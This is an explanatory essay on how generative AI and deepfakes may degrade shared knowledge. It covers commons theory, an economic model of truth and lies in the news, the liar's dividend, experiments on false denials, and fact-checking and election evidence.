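# Generative AI, deepfakes and the degradation of the epistemic commons

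## What does it mean to say that generative AI degrades a shared stock of knowledge?

The epistemic commons is the information, and the means of checking it, that a society shares and no one owns. It includes encyclopedias, news archives, court records and scientific papers. It also includes the institutions and habits people use to tell true reports from false ones, such as peer review, fact-checking desks and the expectation that a recording of someone's voice is that person speaking. The phrase was in use by 2021, when the Consilience Project, a publisher of essays on public life, wrote that a democracy's other mechanisms depend on a healthy epistemic commons.

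Generative AI models learn from very large collections of text, images or sound and produce new material on request. Synthetic media is text, images, audio or video made wholly or largely by such a model. A deepfake is synthetic audio, image or video that depicts a real person saying or doing something they did not. AI slop is low-quality AI content made in bulk, usually for clicks or revenue. Slop can be accurate, and every sentence on a recipe site with ten thousand generated pages could be true.

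Many writers make a mainly economic argument that this material degrades the epistemic commons. Synthetic content has become very cheap to publish, while much of the cost falls on readers, editors and honest witnesses. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit of an act that falls on people other than the one who acts. The damage can occur without anyone intending it. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list "epistemic erosion" among the systemic risks of AI, which can arise without any single system behaving badly. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) extends the concern to AI agents, which may contaminate the sources they draw on.

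### The pasture and the river

The argument takes its form from *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968), in which the biologist Garrett Hardin imagines a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds when he sells it. The extra grazing does about as much harm as the animal brings in, but all the herdsmen share that harm, so if there are a hundred of them, he bears only a hundredth. He therefore gains by adding animals. The others reason the same way, and they all keep adding animals until the pasture fails. A tragedy of the commons is this ruin of a shared resource when each user gains from an act that harms all of them.

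The story of the overgrazed commons fits information badly, because reading a fact does not use it up the way a cow uses up grass. Peter Levine, who has written on knowledge as a commons, quotes Thomas Jefferson's remark that whoever receives an idea from him "receives instruction himself without lessening mine." Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, make the point systematically. They sort goods by how far one person's use leaves less for others and by how hard it is to keep people out. An irrigation system is high on both measures, which makes it a common-pool resource, the kind that overuse can ruin. It is also hard to keep people from using knowledge, but one person's use leaves just as much for others, so knowledge is a public good, like a sunset, and cannot be overused.

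In *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (2007), the information scientist Charlotte Hess and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom went further, arguing that the more people share useful knowledge, the greater the common good. Many writers on knowledge commons at that time feared the opposite of overuse, that patents, licenses and longer copyright terms would restrict access to what people used to share freely.

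Writers on AI sometimes overlook this difficulty. *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (Huang and Siddarth, 2023), an early statement of the case, defines commons as resources that are rival (one person's use leaves less for others) and hard to fence off, but soon afterwards calls digital goods non-rivalrous. Both descriptions can be right only if they apply to different things.

In a less famous passage of his essay, Hardin extended the tragedy of the commons to pollution, where the harm comes from what people put into the commons rather than what they take out. A factory owner discharges his waste untreated because his share of the damage is smaller than the cost of cleaning it. Hardin's examples are sewage, chemicals and fumes, and also "distracting and unpleasant advertising signs," which spoil a shared view without using up anything physical.

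The owner of a content farm publishes thousands of generated articles and collects the advertising revenue. The facts already on the web remain, but readers have less time left after sorting through the new pages, and editors and fact-checkers have less time for each doubtful item. Hess and Ostrom's 2003 article distinguishes between ideas, the artifacts that carry them (a book, a web page) and the facilities that store the artifacts and make them available (a library, an archive, the internet). Ideas do not wear out, but facilities get congested, and they decay when no one pays for their upkeep. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) uses the term "epistemic flood" for when generating plausible content costs far less than checking it, so that a government agency with a fixed staff cannot properly read the submissions it receives.

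Fakes can also deplete trust. Someone who has encountered several convincing ones will trust the next recording less, even if it is genuine. The loss falls on whoever made an honest recording, and the faker bears almost none of it.

The river analogy has weak points. Unlike sewage, which fouls water whether or not anyone looks at it, a generated article harms almost nobody if no search engine ranks it and no reader opens it. A count of synthetic pages is therefore poor evidence of damage without some measure of who sees them or has to check them. Generated material also differs from sewage in that plenty of it is useful to someone. Huang and Siddarth themselves accept that people working with generative AI might produce more creative work overall.

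### Commons that survive

Hardin thought that only outside force or private property could prevent ruin. Because air and water cannot be fenced like a pasture, he recommended controlling pollution through laws or taxes that make it cheaper to treat waste than to dump it. He described this approach as "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon."

Decades of fieldwork have since shown that Hardin generalized too far. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom et al., 1999) reported that more solutions exist than he proposed, and that state ownership and privatization sometimes fail. Hess and Ostrom's 2007 book lists his mistakes. He described a pasture with no rules of access, unlike most real commons. He assumed that the herdsmen hardly talk to one another and care only about their immediate gain, and he considered only two remedies. In fisheries, forests and irrigation systems around the world, users have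 written their own rules and kept the resource going for generations. Governments that took over such resources often made matters worse. In several developing countries, the state nationalized forests that villagers had managed, then lacked the money and staff to guard them, and the forests became open to anyone.

The arrangements that lasted tended to have clear boundaries, rules that the people affected could help to change, members who watched one another's conduct, penalties that started small and grew with repetition, and inexpensive ways to settle disputes. Hess and Ostrom warn that these findings come from small, homogeneous groups, and leave open whether the same features matter in something as large as the knowledge commons.

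Editors of a scientific journal or an online encyclopedia can control who contributes and reject bad work. The open web has no such controls, and penalties do little to deter an anonymous publisher who can open a new site the same afternoon. So the epistemic commons is probably best understood as a mix of areas with working rules and areas that resemble Hardin's pasture. Making and enforcing rules takes time and money and benefits even people who do none of the work, and cheap AI-generated content adds to that work.

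### Three claims inside one

"Degrades" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest.

The claim that generative AI degrades a shared stock of knowledge can mean that true evidence becomes less convincing. Where fakes are common, a politician caught on tape can falsely claim that the tape is fake, and the benefit of that lie is called the liar's dividend. The claim can also mean that synthetic content misleads people, or that people grow so wary that they stop trusting accurate sources. Or it can mean that people stop contributing knowledge. If AI services reuse a site's content so well that few readers still visit it, volunteers may stop writing for it. This is called the "paradox of reuse."

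These harms can occur separately. An encyclopedia might lose its editors even if voters see through every false denial. Fakes might fool hardly anyone and still give a guilty politician an excuse to dismiss real evidence as fake.

In a March 2023 paper, Huang and Siddarth warned of low-quality data poisoning the information sphere, of opponents dismissing genuine popular movements as machine-made, and of weaker incentives to contribute to shared knowledge. They wrote that very few of these issues had been studied for generative models, and none extensively.

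The more recent *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, June 2026) groups the dangers by mechanism. Its thirty authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the psychologists David Rand and Gordon Pennycook. AI can persuade and manipulate people. It also encourages cognitive offloading, in which people hand over thinking they used to do themselves. When people and AI systems learn from each other's output, the range of ideas in circulation can narrow. Not all of this is a commons problem in Hardin's sense. A student who lets a chatbot do the reasoning bears most of the loss, and there is an externality only to the extent that other people relied on the student to notice mistakes. Yang and colleagues also think AI could improve collective reasoning to an unprecedented degree, though not by default.

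### A model of truth and lies in the news

None of this establishes when the damage should occur or how large it should be. In *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025) use a small economic model to give conditions for it. They model what news producers choose to make when their income depends on visits from readers.

Producers can publish truthful or untruthful content, and a lie costs a fraction θ of what a truth costs to make, where θ lies between 0 and 1. A share ω of consumers, the informed, spot every lie without effort and ignore it. The rest cannot tell lies from truths. Both groups spend more time reading when there is more content that they regard as information, and a parameter σ, also between 0 and 1, sets how fast that time grows. Doubling this content nearly doubles reading time when σ is near 1 and hardly changes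 it when σ is near 0. Intermediaries such as search engines, social media and AI assistants take a share λ of this attention, and producers earn nothing from that share.

A producer can make truthful content or lies. One more unit of truthful content earns A from informed readers and B from uninformed readers. One more unit of lies earns only B, but costs a fraction θ as much to produce. If B is below θ(A + B), nobody lies. If B is higher, producers switch to lies. Truthful content then becomes scarce, informed readers concentrate on what remains, and A rises until B = θ(A + B), where lying no longer pays better than telling the truth.

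In the simplest version, where both groups place the same value on new information, solving that equation gives the share of lies in new information:

P = 1 − [(ω/(1−ω)) · (θ/(1−θ))]^(1/(1−σ))

When the bracket exceeds 1, P is zero and the market produces only truth. This condition simplifies to ω + θ > 1, so better detection and costlier lies can substitute for each other one for one.

The numbers below are illustrative. No one has measured these quantities for any real news market.

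| Informed share ω | Relative cost of lies θ | σ | Value of the bracket | Share of lies P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 59% |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 1.29 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 42% |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 89% |

In this model, no one lies when 60 percent of consumers are informed and lies cost half as much as truth. If a new technology cuts the relative cost of lies to 0.3 and the informed share stays the same, about 59 percent of new information is lies. If better detection tools then raise the informed share to 75 percent, the lies disappear again. The share of lies rises steeply but continuously as their relative cost falls. With 60 percent of consumers informed, lies first appear when the relative cost drops below 0.4, and at 0.35 they already make up about 35 percent of new information.

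The lies also displace truth, since they compete with it for the attention of uninformed readers. The fall in θ from 0.5 to 0.3 raises total output by about 74 percent and cuts truthful output by about 28 percent if the existing stock of information stays fixed and production costs rise with volume, as they do in the calibration behind Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's graphs.

The intermediaries' share λ does not appear in the formula because taking attention away from producers reduces the payoffs to truth and lies by the same proportion. A higher λ therefore reduces the amount of new information without changing the mix of truth and lies. With the same calibration, raising λ from 0.2 to 0.4 immediately cuts new output by a quarter. Output then falls further, because old news goes out of date and a smaller stock makes new reporting harder. AI also helps people find and use existing information,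 which may outweigh the loss for a time, but past some point the only steady state is a stock of zero. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet call this an information collapse. A separate model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues has a similar outcome, called knowledge collapse, a lasting state in which people stop producing the general knowledge that everyone relies on.

### What AI does to the numbers, and what the model leaves out

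Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet are fairly confident that AI lowers θ, the cost of producing lies relative to truthful work. Inventing a story now costs almost nothing, while a reporter still has to go to the courthouse. That seems right for original reporting, but AI also makes truthful work cheaper when it transcribes interviews or searches documents. The share of lies grows only if AI reduces the cost of lying proportionally more than the cost of truthful work.

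They are less sure about ω. Producers can use AI to make lies harder to detect, and consumers can use it to detect them, a contest the authors call the "drone war effect." They expect the producers to win, so that ω falls, because people are visibly using AI to run bots and spread fake news, while AI assistants make things up and users do not check everything they read. The authors "presume" this outcome, presenting it as a guess. It is a reasonable one given conditions in September 2025, but they do not base it on any measurement of how well people with AI tools tell truth from falsehood.

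It is also hard to reconcile with another part of their argument. They say the unreliability of AI assistants currently protects news producers, because readers still check the original source. If the assistants became reliable, readers who use them would be harder to fool, which raises ω and drives out lies. But those readers would also stop visiting the sources, which raises λ and makes it harder for producers of true news to survive. The two dangers in the model therefore partly trade off against each other, and a world with very good AI might have few lies but little new reporting.

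In a published commentary on the model's other assumptions, *Discussion of "The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem"*, Wei Li (2025) praises the framework and asks for several extensions, of which reputation may be the most important. In the model, what producers publish today has no effect on what they earn later. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet concede in a footnote that adding reputation might matter, and they cite an experiment with a German newspaper in which concern about AI fakes raised demand for the most trusted sources. A lie that drives away future readers reduces an outlet's income, and Li treats reputation, like legal liability, as raising the effective cost of lying. In the worked example, an outlet whose lies cost it 0.3 in production and another 0.15 in lost custom faces a θ of 0.45 and has no reason to lie.

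This protection covers only publishers who expect to keep operating under the same name, so it excludes throwaway sites. Li therefore suggests treating validated and unvalidated channels separately. For established outlets, policy would aim for clear attribution, a share of the intermediaries' revenue, and provenance marks, which are data attached to a file that record its origin and any changes. For everyone else, policy would aim to make deception expensive, and Hardin's tax on polluters would be one way to do this by raising θ.

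The model's treatment of detection is even cruder, because a consumer catches either every lie or none, and those who catch them all spend no effort doing so. If screening took no effort, checkers' time would not be scarce, yet it is the scarce resource in the pollution analogy. Li proposes that quality should vary by degree, that detection should be probabilistic, and that people should become informed only by devoting time and tools to it. The model would then predict that as lies multiply, checking becomes more worthwhile and more people do it, which holds the lies back until they become rare, people check less and the lies return. Li also points out that AI lets a liar target particular people, including some who would normally count as informed.

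The formula has a further limit. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet derive the formula by assuming that old lies do not affect the value or cost of new information, and they defend this by supposing that uninformed readers soon see through a lie. So P describes what producers put into circulation, but not how many people end up with false beliefs or for how long.

The model also fits some parts of the epistemic commons better than others, because it describes news funded by advertising. Li notes that grants, subscriptions and patents fund science, so it depends less on website visits, though the difference could narrow if people also come to find research mainly through AI assistants.

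Li's last complaint is that without even rough values for ω, θ and λ, a reader cannot tell how large the effects are or which matters most. The table supports this, since in its bottom rows the share of lies ranges from 42 percent to 89 percent depending on σ alone, with the same readers and the same cost of lying. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet agree that measurement is the next task, and would start with the relative cost of lies, the informed share and the revenue that intermediaries capture.

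## Can liars now dismiss true evidence as fake?

The liar's dividend depends on readers who see something true and refuse to believe it, and Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model has no such readers. *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2018) named the dividend and argued that a false denial becomes more credible as people learn that software can forge a face or a voice, even when nobody has forged anything in the particular case. Accurate warnings about deepfakes therefore help the liar too.

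Most of *Deep Fakes* concerns forgeries that fool people. It opens with a doctored picture from 2018 in which Emma González, a survivor of the Parkland school shooting, appears to tear up the US Constitution. She had actually torn up a shooting target, and journalists could expose the fake quickly because the real image was already widely available. Wide availability also protects genuine recordings against false denials, since it is harder for a liar to dismiss footage with many copies and a known origin than a single leaked clip.

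### What a recording is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows why the denial becomes more credible:

odds after the recording = odds before × P(recording appears | it happened) / P(recording appears | it did not happen)

Suppose a voter thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a minister took a bribe, or odds of 1 to 4. If the minister did take it, a convincing recording would surface half the time. If not, one would surface only once in 200 times, because forging one is hard. A recording is then 100 times more likely if the bribe happened, so seeing one raises the odds to 25 to 1, and the voter is 96 percent sure. If forgery became easy and a convincing fake surfaced one time in ten when there was no bribe, a recording would be only 5 times more likely if the bribe happened. The same footage would then raise the odds to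 only 5 to 4, and the voter would be 56 percent sure.

These numbers are illustrative, as are those in the table, which repeats the calculation for other starting beliefs.

| Belief before the recording | Belief after, ratio of 100 | Belief after, ratio of 20 | Belief after, ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 51% | 21% |
| 20% | 96% | 83% | 56% |
| 60% | 99% | 97% | 88% |

Easy forgery most helps people with good reputations dismiss true evidence as fake. When real evidence implicates a minister, a voter who already suspected the minister stays fairly sure of the wrongdoing, while a voter who thought the minister honest now doubts evidence that would once have nearly convinced them. In a divided country, that second voter is likely to be one of the minister's supporters.

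*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the liar's dividend as one minus the probability viewers assign to a genuine recording being genuine. In the paper's example, it rises from 4 percent to 44 percent. The dividend depends on how common viewers think fakes are, which may differ a good deal from how common they actually are.

Corroboration can restore much of the lost confidence. A second recording with a ratio of 5, made independently of the first, brings the voter's confidence back up to 86 percent, and a third brings it to 97 percent. But recordings that could all have come from one forger are not independent.

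The accused person's response is also evidence. If lying has few consequences, guilty and innocent people will both deny an accusation, so a denial alone is weak evidence either way. Silence is stronger evidence of guilt, since an innocent person would normally speak up, and an apology is nearly conclusive. Experiments on the liar's dividend must compare denial with another response, and their results depend heavily on whether that response is silence or an apology.

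### Did anyone ever trust the camera?

Philosophers disagree about how much a society loses when that ratio falls. Don Fallis, in *Seeing is not believing*, starts from the fact that people have too little time to verify everything and need some sources they can simply trust. His paper *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) explains the threat through the information that videos carry, and according to Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), he expects videos to carry less of it once they are easy to fake. This is close to the Bayesian account. *Real Fakes* argues that fakes can take away a person's good grounds for a true belief, so even a viewer who still believes a genuine video may no longer have good grounds for believing it.

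Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, focuses more on how people behave when they might be recorded. Most of what anyone knows comes from what other people say, and recordings help keep those people honest. Sometimes a recording exposes a lie. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from June 1972 revealed him ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. More often, Rini thinks, recordings work by deterrence, because a witness whose account may later be checked against one has a reason to be truthful and careful. She calls this role the "epistemic backstop". She fears that after a series of public quarrels over disputed recordings, people who testify about public events will stop worrying that a recording could contradict them.

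Rini's argument rests on a distinction between photographs and paintings. A photograph gives its viewer something close to perception, whereas a painting shows only what the painter chose to put there, so trusting it means trusting the painter. Rini expects that repeated disputes over recordings will make them like paintings, only as reliable as whoever made them. Recordings would then be a form of testimony and could no longer serve as an independent check on it.

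She calls these predictions speculative and addresses the objection that people kept trusting photographs as evidence after Photoshop. She replies, among other things, that moving pictures grip people more than stills, and that a forger asked for a second video to back up the first can use machine learning to make one.

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, rejects her starting point. He argues that nobody ever relied on the camera alone. People trust a thermometer because other people design, calibrate and maintain thermometers properly, and they trust news photographs because newsrooms regard manipulation as unprofessional and punish it. Deepfakes add to the many existing violations of these norms, such as misleading edits, false captions and footage slowed down for effect. He therefore sees only a change of degree, and says the same of the loss Fallis describes.

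His history of photography is the strongest part of the case. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who made "spirit photographs" by double exposure, a New York newspaper asked who could trust a photograph from then on. Two years later Eugène Appert pasted the heads of Paris Communards onto actors' bodies and sold the results as pictures of real atrocities. In 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "everybody" faked. News photography became more trustworthy after that, without detection software, because photographers made accuracy part of their professional identity and turned "faker" into an insult.

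But that recovery took decades and depended on professionals with reputations to lose. Much of the footage that embarrasses powerful people comes from bystanders' phones or anonymous leaks, which newsroom norms don't cover. A change of degree can also be large, as the drop from 96 to 56 percent shows. Habgood-Coote's remark that most deepfakes were "superbly janky" is now out of date.

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, Ferrara (2026) writes that tools now produce convincing audio and video at negligible cost, and warns that societies may rationally come to discount digital evidence altogether. Establishing what happened would then take more time and money, which he calls an "epistemic tax". The paper is an argument and a forecast. For instance, he predicts more strategic denials in prominent disputes but gives no count of them.

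"Altogether" is probably too strong. By Bayes' rule, a recording is worthless as evidence only if it would be just as likely to appear whether or not the event took place. That may be nearly true of an anonymous clip of a much-hated politician, but it isn't true of footage from a reporter whose job depends on its being real, so a rational viewer would discount the clip far more than the footage. Ferrara's own advice fits this distinction, since he wants institutions to rely less on how an item looks and more on the procedure that produced it. He and Habgood-Coote hold similar views on that practical question.

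### Experiments on false denials

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments that tested whether audiences reward a false denial. They ran between February 2021 and November 2022, with 15,287 American adults. Each participant read about or watched a real incident in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Some then saw a rebuttal, written for the study, claiming that the story was false or the video was a deepfake. One version appealed to general uncertainty about what is true, and the other blamed political opponents to rally supporters. Participants then rated their willingness to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

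The table shows the main changes in support, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. Political psychologists usually consider 0.1 small and 0.2 medium.

| Date | Form of the scandal | Compared with | Appeal to uncertainty | Blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Text | Silence | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| November 2022 | Text | Silence | +0.24 | +0.21 |
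| February 2021 | Video | Silence | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| November 2022 | Video | Silence | No clear effect | +0.14 |
| October 2021 | Text | Apology | +0.10 | Not tested |

The lie worked against written reports. In the first experiment, 44 percent of people who read only the report said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who also read a false rebuttal. Blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 among people in the politician's own party and by 0.17 among people on the other side.

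Politicians, however, could deny written reports long before generative AI. Schiff and colleagues also tested a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation, and the gap between its effect and that of the misinformation claim was only 0.06, too small to distinguish from chance. They acknowledge that the liar's dividend may be no larger today than in the past, but add that plain denials may also work better now than they used to. The clearest effect in these experiments therefore does not depend on deepfakes, and there is only weak evidence that calling a report fake adds to it.

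The video results run against what Chesney and Citron's argument would suggest. Claims that a genuine video was a deepfake failed in three of four tests. The exception, in November 2022, came just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been unusually strong. By then, 8 percent of participants said they had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22 percent in the first experiment. The two experiments also recruited through different survey platforms, and the data cannot separate these explanations. Part of the difference between text and video may come from the wording of the rebuttals, since "this story is false" is easier to accept than "someone fabricated this video".

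It is less clear whether the lies worked by changing what people believed. Three of the experiments that compared a lie with silence found no significant change in belief. A later one asked more clearly whether the politician "really said" the words. Forty-four percent of those who saw no reply thought so, compared with 35 or 36 percent of those who saw a false rebuttal. Some participants may simply have admired the politician for fighting back.

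The lies did not lower trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a lie than after an apology, but it was also lower after a plain denial than after an apology. Schiff and colleagues suspect that the apology raised trust by confirming the reporting. In a separate test, a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim eliminated the gain in support. That gain had been only 0.08 standard deviations and barely detectable, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence that fact-checks work.

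The setting probably made the lie look more effective, because the rebuttal followed the scandal within moments. But it may also have weakened the effect, because the politicians were retired and had no loyal media outlets repeating their denials.

### A German result that seems to disagree

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought it was too early to conclude that video resists false denials, because viewers had found half of Schiff and colleagues' clips somewhat familiar, and familiarity makes information seem truer. In early 2024, Grohmann and colleagues showed 182 German-speaking participants, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two American state legislators slurring his or her words, along with the claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either a statement calling the video a deepfake or an apology.

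On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, politicians who claimed a video was a deepfake scored about 4.2 and those who apologized scored about 3.0. This large difference does not overturn the American result, because an apology admits guilt. A politician who confesses to being drunk at work loses standing even if nobody doubts the video. Schiff and colleagues compared the deepfake claim with silence, which admits much less, and never tested an apology for a scandal caught on video.

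Grohmann and colleagues' own analysis supports this reading. They estimated that participants' doubts about the video accounted for 0.20 points of the 1.22-point effect, or about a sixth. Even that estimate is uncertain, because people who thought well of the politician may have been readier to doubt the clip. The deepfake claim raised suspicion of genuine footage by nearly one point on a seven-point scale. But for one of the two politicians, the average viewer was undecided about whether the video was genuine even after reading an apology for what it showed. Repeating the experiment with unfamiliar clips and a politician who doesn't respond would be more informative. Ideally, the viewers would have seen what the video generators of 2026 can do.

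A Dutch study in which the accusation came from a third party gives better evidence that people can be talked out of believing a real video. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed 788 adults a genuine clip of the European commissioner Frans Timmermans promoting the EU's climate plan. Some then read a bogus fact-check that called the clip either inaccurate or a deepfake made by the climate lobby. Both versions lowered the clip's credibility by similar amounts, even though participants found the deepfake accusation less believable. The drop was still measurable three days later. It was largest among people who considered climate change urgent, perhaps because they cared most about getting the facts right.

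Participants came to doubt a piece of evidence about the climate plan, but their support for the plan did not change, so an effect on credibility is poor evidence of an effect on politics. The Dutch experiment also complicates the hopeful American finding that a fact-check can restore a true story's credibility, because a counterfeit fact-check can damage it. Much therefore depends on whether readers can tell which fact-checkers deserve trust, so Habgood-Coote's point about social practices applies here too.

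### Denials and doubts outside the laboratory

Some well-known denials have failed. In 2018 a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, of sexual harassment and released a recording. Rini recounts that Fukuda conceded the voice might sound like his but said he could not tell, since he heard his own voice only through his body. The public did not believe him, and he soon resigned.

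Tesla's lawyers made a related argument in a California lawsuit over a fatal crash. The dead driver's family wanted to question Elon Musk under oath about recorded statements on the safety of the company's driver-assistance system. The lawyers replied that he could not recall the details and that, like many public figures, he was often the subject of deepfakes. In a tentative ruling in April 2023, the judge called the argument deeply troubling and ordered him to give limited testimony.

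A court, unlike voters, can force a decision on whether evidence is genuine, but a false denial may still help the accused even if the court rejects it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), on the International Criminal Court, notes that a commander who calls a video of an unlawful order a forgery can delay the proceedings and force the other side into an expensive dispute between experts without persuading the judges. In Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, Schiff and colleagues point to disputed recordings on which specialists reached no firm conclusion, and to detection software that proved unreliable.

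The public or a politician's opponents can also come to doubt a genuine recording without a liar prompting them. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, calls genuine material rejected in this way "perceived" deepfakes. Hameleers and Marquart relate that in March 2022 supporters of Ukraine dismissed an authentic video of Vladimir Putin because of a glitch where his hand passed a microphone. The consequences were more serious in Gabon, where President Ali Bongo appeared in a video in late 2018 after a stroke and months out of sight. Some opponents thought he was dead and called the video machine-made. It now seems to have been genuine, but Rini writes that the accusation contributed to a failed coup.

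By March 2026 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, faced a similar problem. He posted a "proof of life" video while AI was feeding doubts about what was real, according to the headline of a news report by Stuart Thompson and Tiffany Hsu, cited in *Liar's dividend*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. Unlike Fukuda, he was not trying to explain away a recording, but the doubts were strong enough that he had to prove he was alive.

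## Have deepfakes and cheap persuasion changed what people believe and whom they trust?

Netanyahu had to prove he was alive because people expected fakes, but people can expect fakes without having seen many. Fact-checkers keep count of the fakes that reach them. *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025), by the British charity Full Fact, reports that the charity suspected AI in four of the checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025. Its *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks.

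The first two figures are monthly counts and the last is a share, so they can't be read as a single trend. Full Fact published just over 750 fact checks and related pieces in 2025, about 62 a month, so 27 would have been more than two-fifths of an average month's output. The definitions may also differ, since AI can be involved in a false claim without having generated it. The increase from 4 to 27 is probably real, but the share isn't evidence of a further rise.

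These numbers don't measure how many fakes people saw or believed. If fact-checkers review ten doubtful pictures that each reached a few thousand people and one misleading statistic that reached five million, the pictures account for ten of the eleven checks. Full Fact does not claim that its 2025 comparison is rigorous, and it warns that the cases its staff choose may not reflect how common AI content is.

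Full Fact's checkers also find that people misuse genuine information more often than they invent things, according to the charity's *A system under strain* (2026). In April 2026 they looked at local election leaflets from across England and found more than 50 with a chart or graphic. At least 14 of those gave no reliable evidence for a claim about how people would vote locally, or misled in some other way. Several had bars out of proportion to the numbers beside them, which can be done without generative AI.

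To judge how much AI fakery does harm, Full Fact and the University of Westminster assessed 112 items for Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*. People in the UK had seen these items tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. The assessors judged that 94 items gave a substantially false picture, but that only 46 of the 112 had a substantive potential to contribute to specific consequences such as unrest, fraud or damage to health. The other 66 had little or no such potential. Because the sample was hand-picked and the judgments concern potential harm, the results don't show what share of all AI fakes is harmful, or that any of the 46 items hurt anyone.

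### Why more fakes need not mean more false beliefs

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that supply never limited the spread of misinformation. It was already plentiful and free before generative AI, yet the average internet user consumed very little of it. A small, very active group consumed most of it. They had the same access as everyone else but differed in their low trust in institutions or strong partisanship. Attention is also finite, so additional false articles mostly compete with existing ones for the same readers.

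Simon, Altay and Mercier make a similar case about quality. People could already make convincing fakes with Photoshop, they argue, and most of the public would not see the improved ones anyway. AI can also improve reliable journalism, which people read much more of. Suppose someone reads 98 reliable articles and 2 false ones a month. If AI leads this person to read 10 percent more reliable articles, that adds about 10. To add as many false ones, the number they read would have to grow almost sixfold, from 2 to about 12. That is a 490 percent increase, 49 times the increase for reliable articles and within the range of 20 to 100 times that the three cite.

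A false report, published the day before a vote, that a candidate has withdrawn may do harm that ten accurate articles about the budget cannot repair. The arithmetic leaves this out because it counts accurate articles as cancelling out false ones.

The argument also conflicts with Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, in which people read lies because they cannot recognize them. If committed partisans seek lies out, better detection tools will stop fewer of them from reading lies than the model implies. Both accounts are probably right about some readers, and how many readers fit each one matters more for policy than the number of fakes.

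The demand argument works less well for people who encounter a fake while trying to find out what is true. In November 2025, Full Fact found that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, and the AI summaries in Google Lens had described fake imagery as showing a real attack on a train at Huntingdon. People who consult such tools want accurate information but may be told that a fake is real. Simon, Altay and Mercier set chatbot errors aside in 2023, partly because the tools were changing fast. By 2026, 10 percent of respondents to the Reuters Institute's international news survey used chatbots for news, up three percentage points from the year before, according to Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026).

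Simon, Altay and Mercier also concede that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media and that the effects could be worse elsewhere.

### What elections have shown

The sceptics' best evidence comes from the 2024 elections. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of political AI use. In 39 of the 78, they found no intent to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that someone could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. In the American campaign, the News Literacy Project recorded seven times as many cruder fakes, such as slowed-down speech or misleading cuts, as AI-generated items.

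A few hundred dollars is little to spend on one video, but ten thousand videos at $300 each would cost $3 million. The estimate therefore supports the claim that AI added little to the fakes of 2024 more strongly than it supports a forecast about mass-produced fakes. Kapoor and Narayanan also note that their database may have missed many cases, though other counts were low too. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* cites a search that found 215 deepfakes across 50 national elections that year, and Meta's estimate that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the fact-checked misinformation on its platforms.

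Weak demand may be only part of the reason for these low numbers. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) attributes them partly to the legal and reputational risks of hidden fakes, which lead consultants and influencers to make their use of AI obvious or to use it for promotion. For example, after a robocall in a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary, the Federal Communications Commission fined the man responsible $6 million. If penalties like this kept the numbers down, the 2024 record is a poor guide to what anonymous or foreign operators will do.

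In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a deepfake imitating a bulletin from the national broadcaster, RTÉ, showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. This kind of fake is more dangerous because it does not need an audience that wants to believe it. It could have kept Connolly's own supporters from voting. She won with about 63 percent of first-preference votes, so the fake did not decide the election, but with a margin that wide, the loss of a few thousand votes would not be noticeable.

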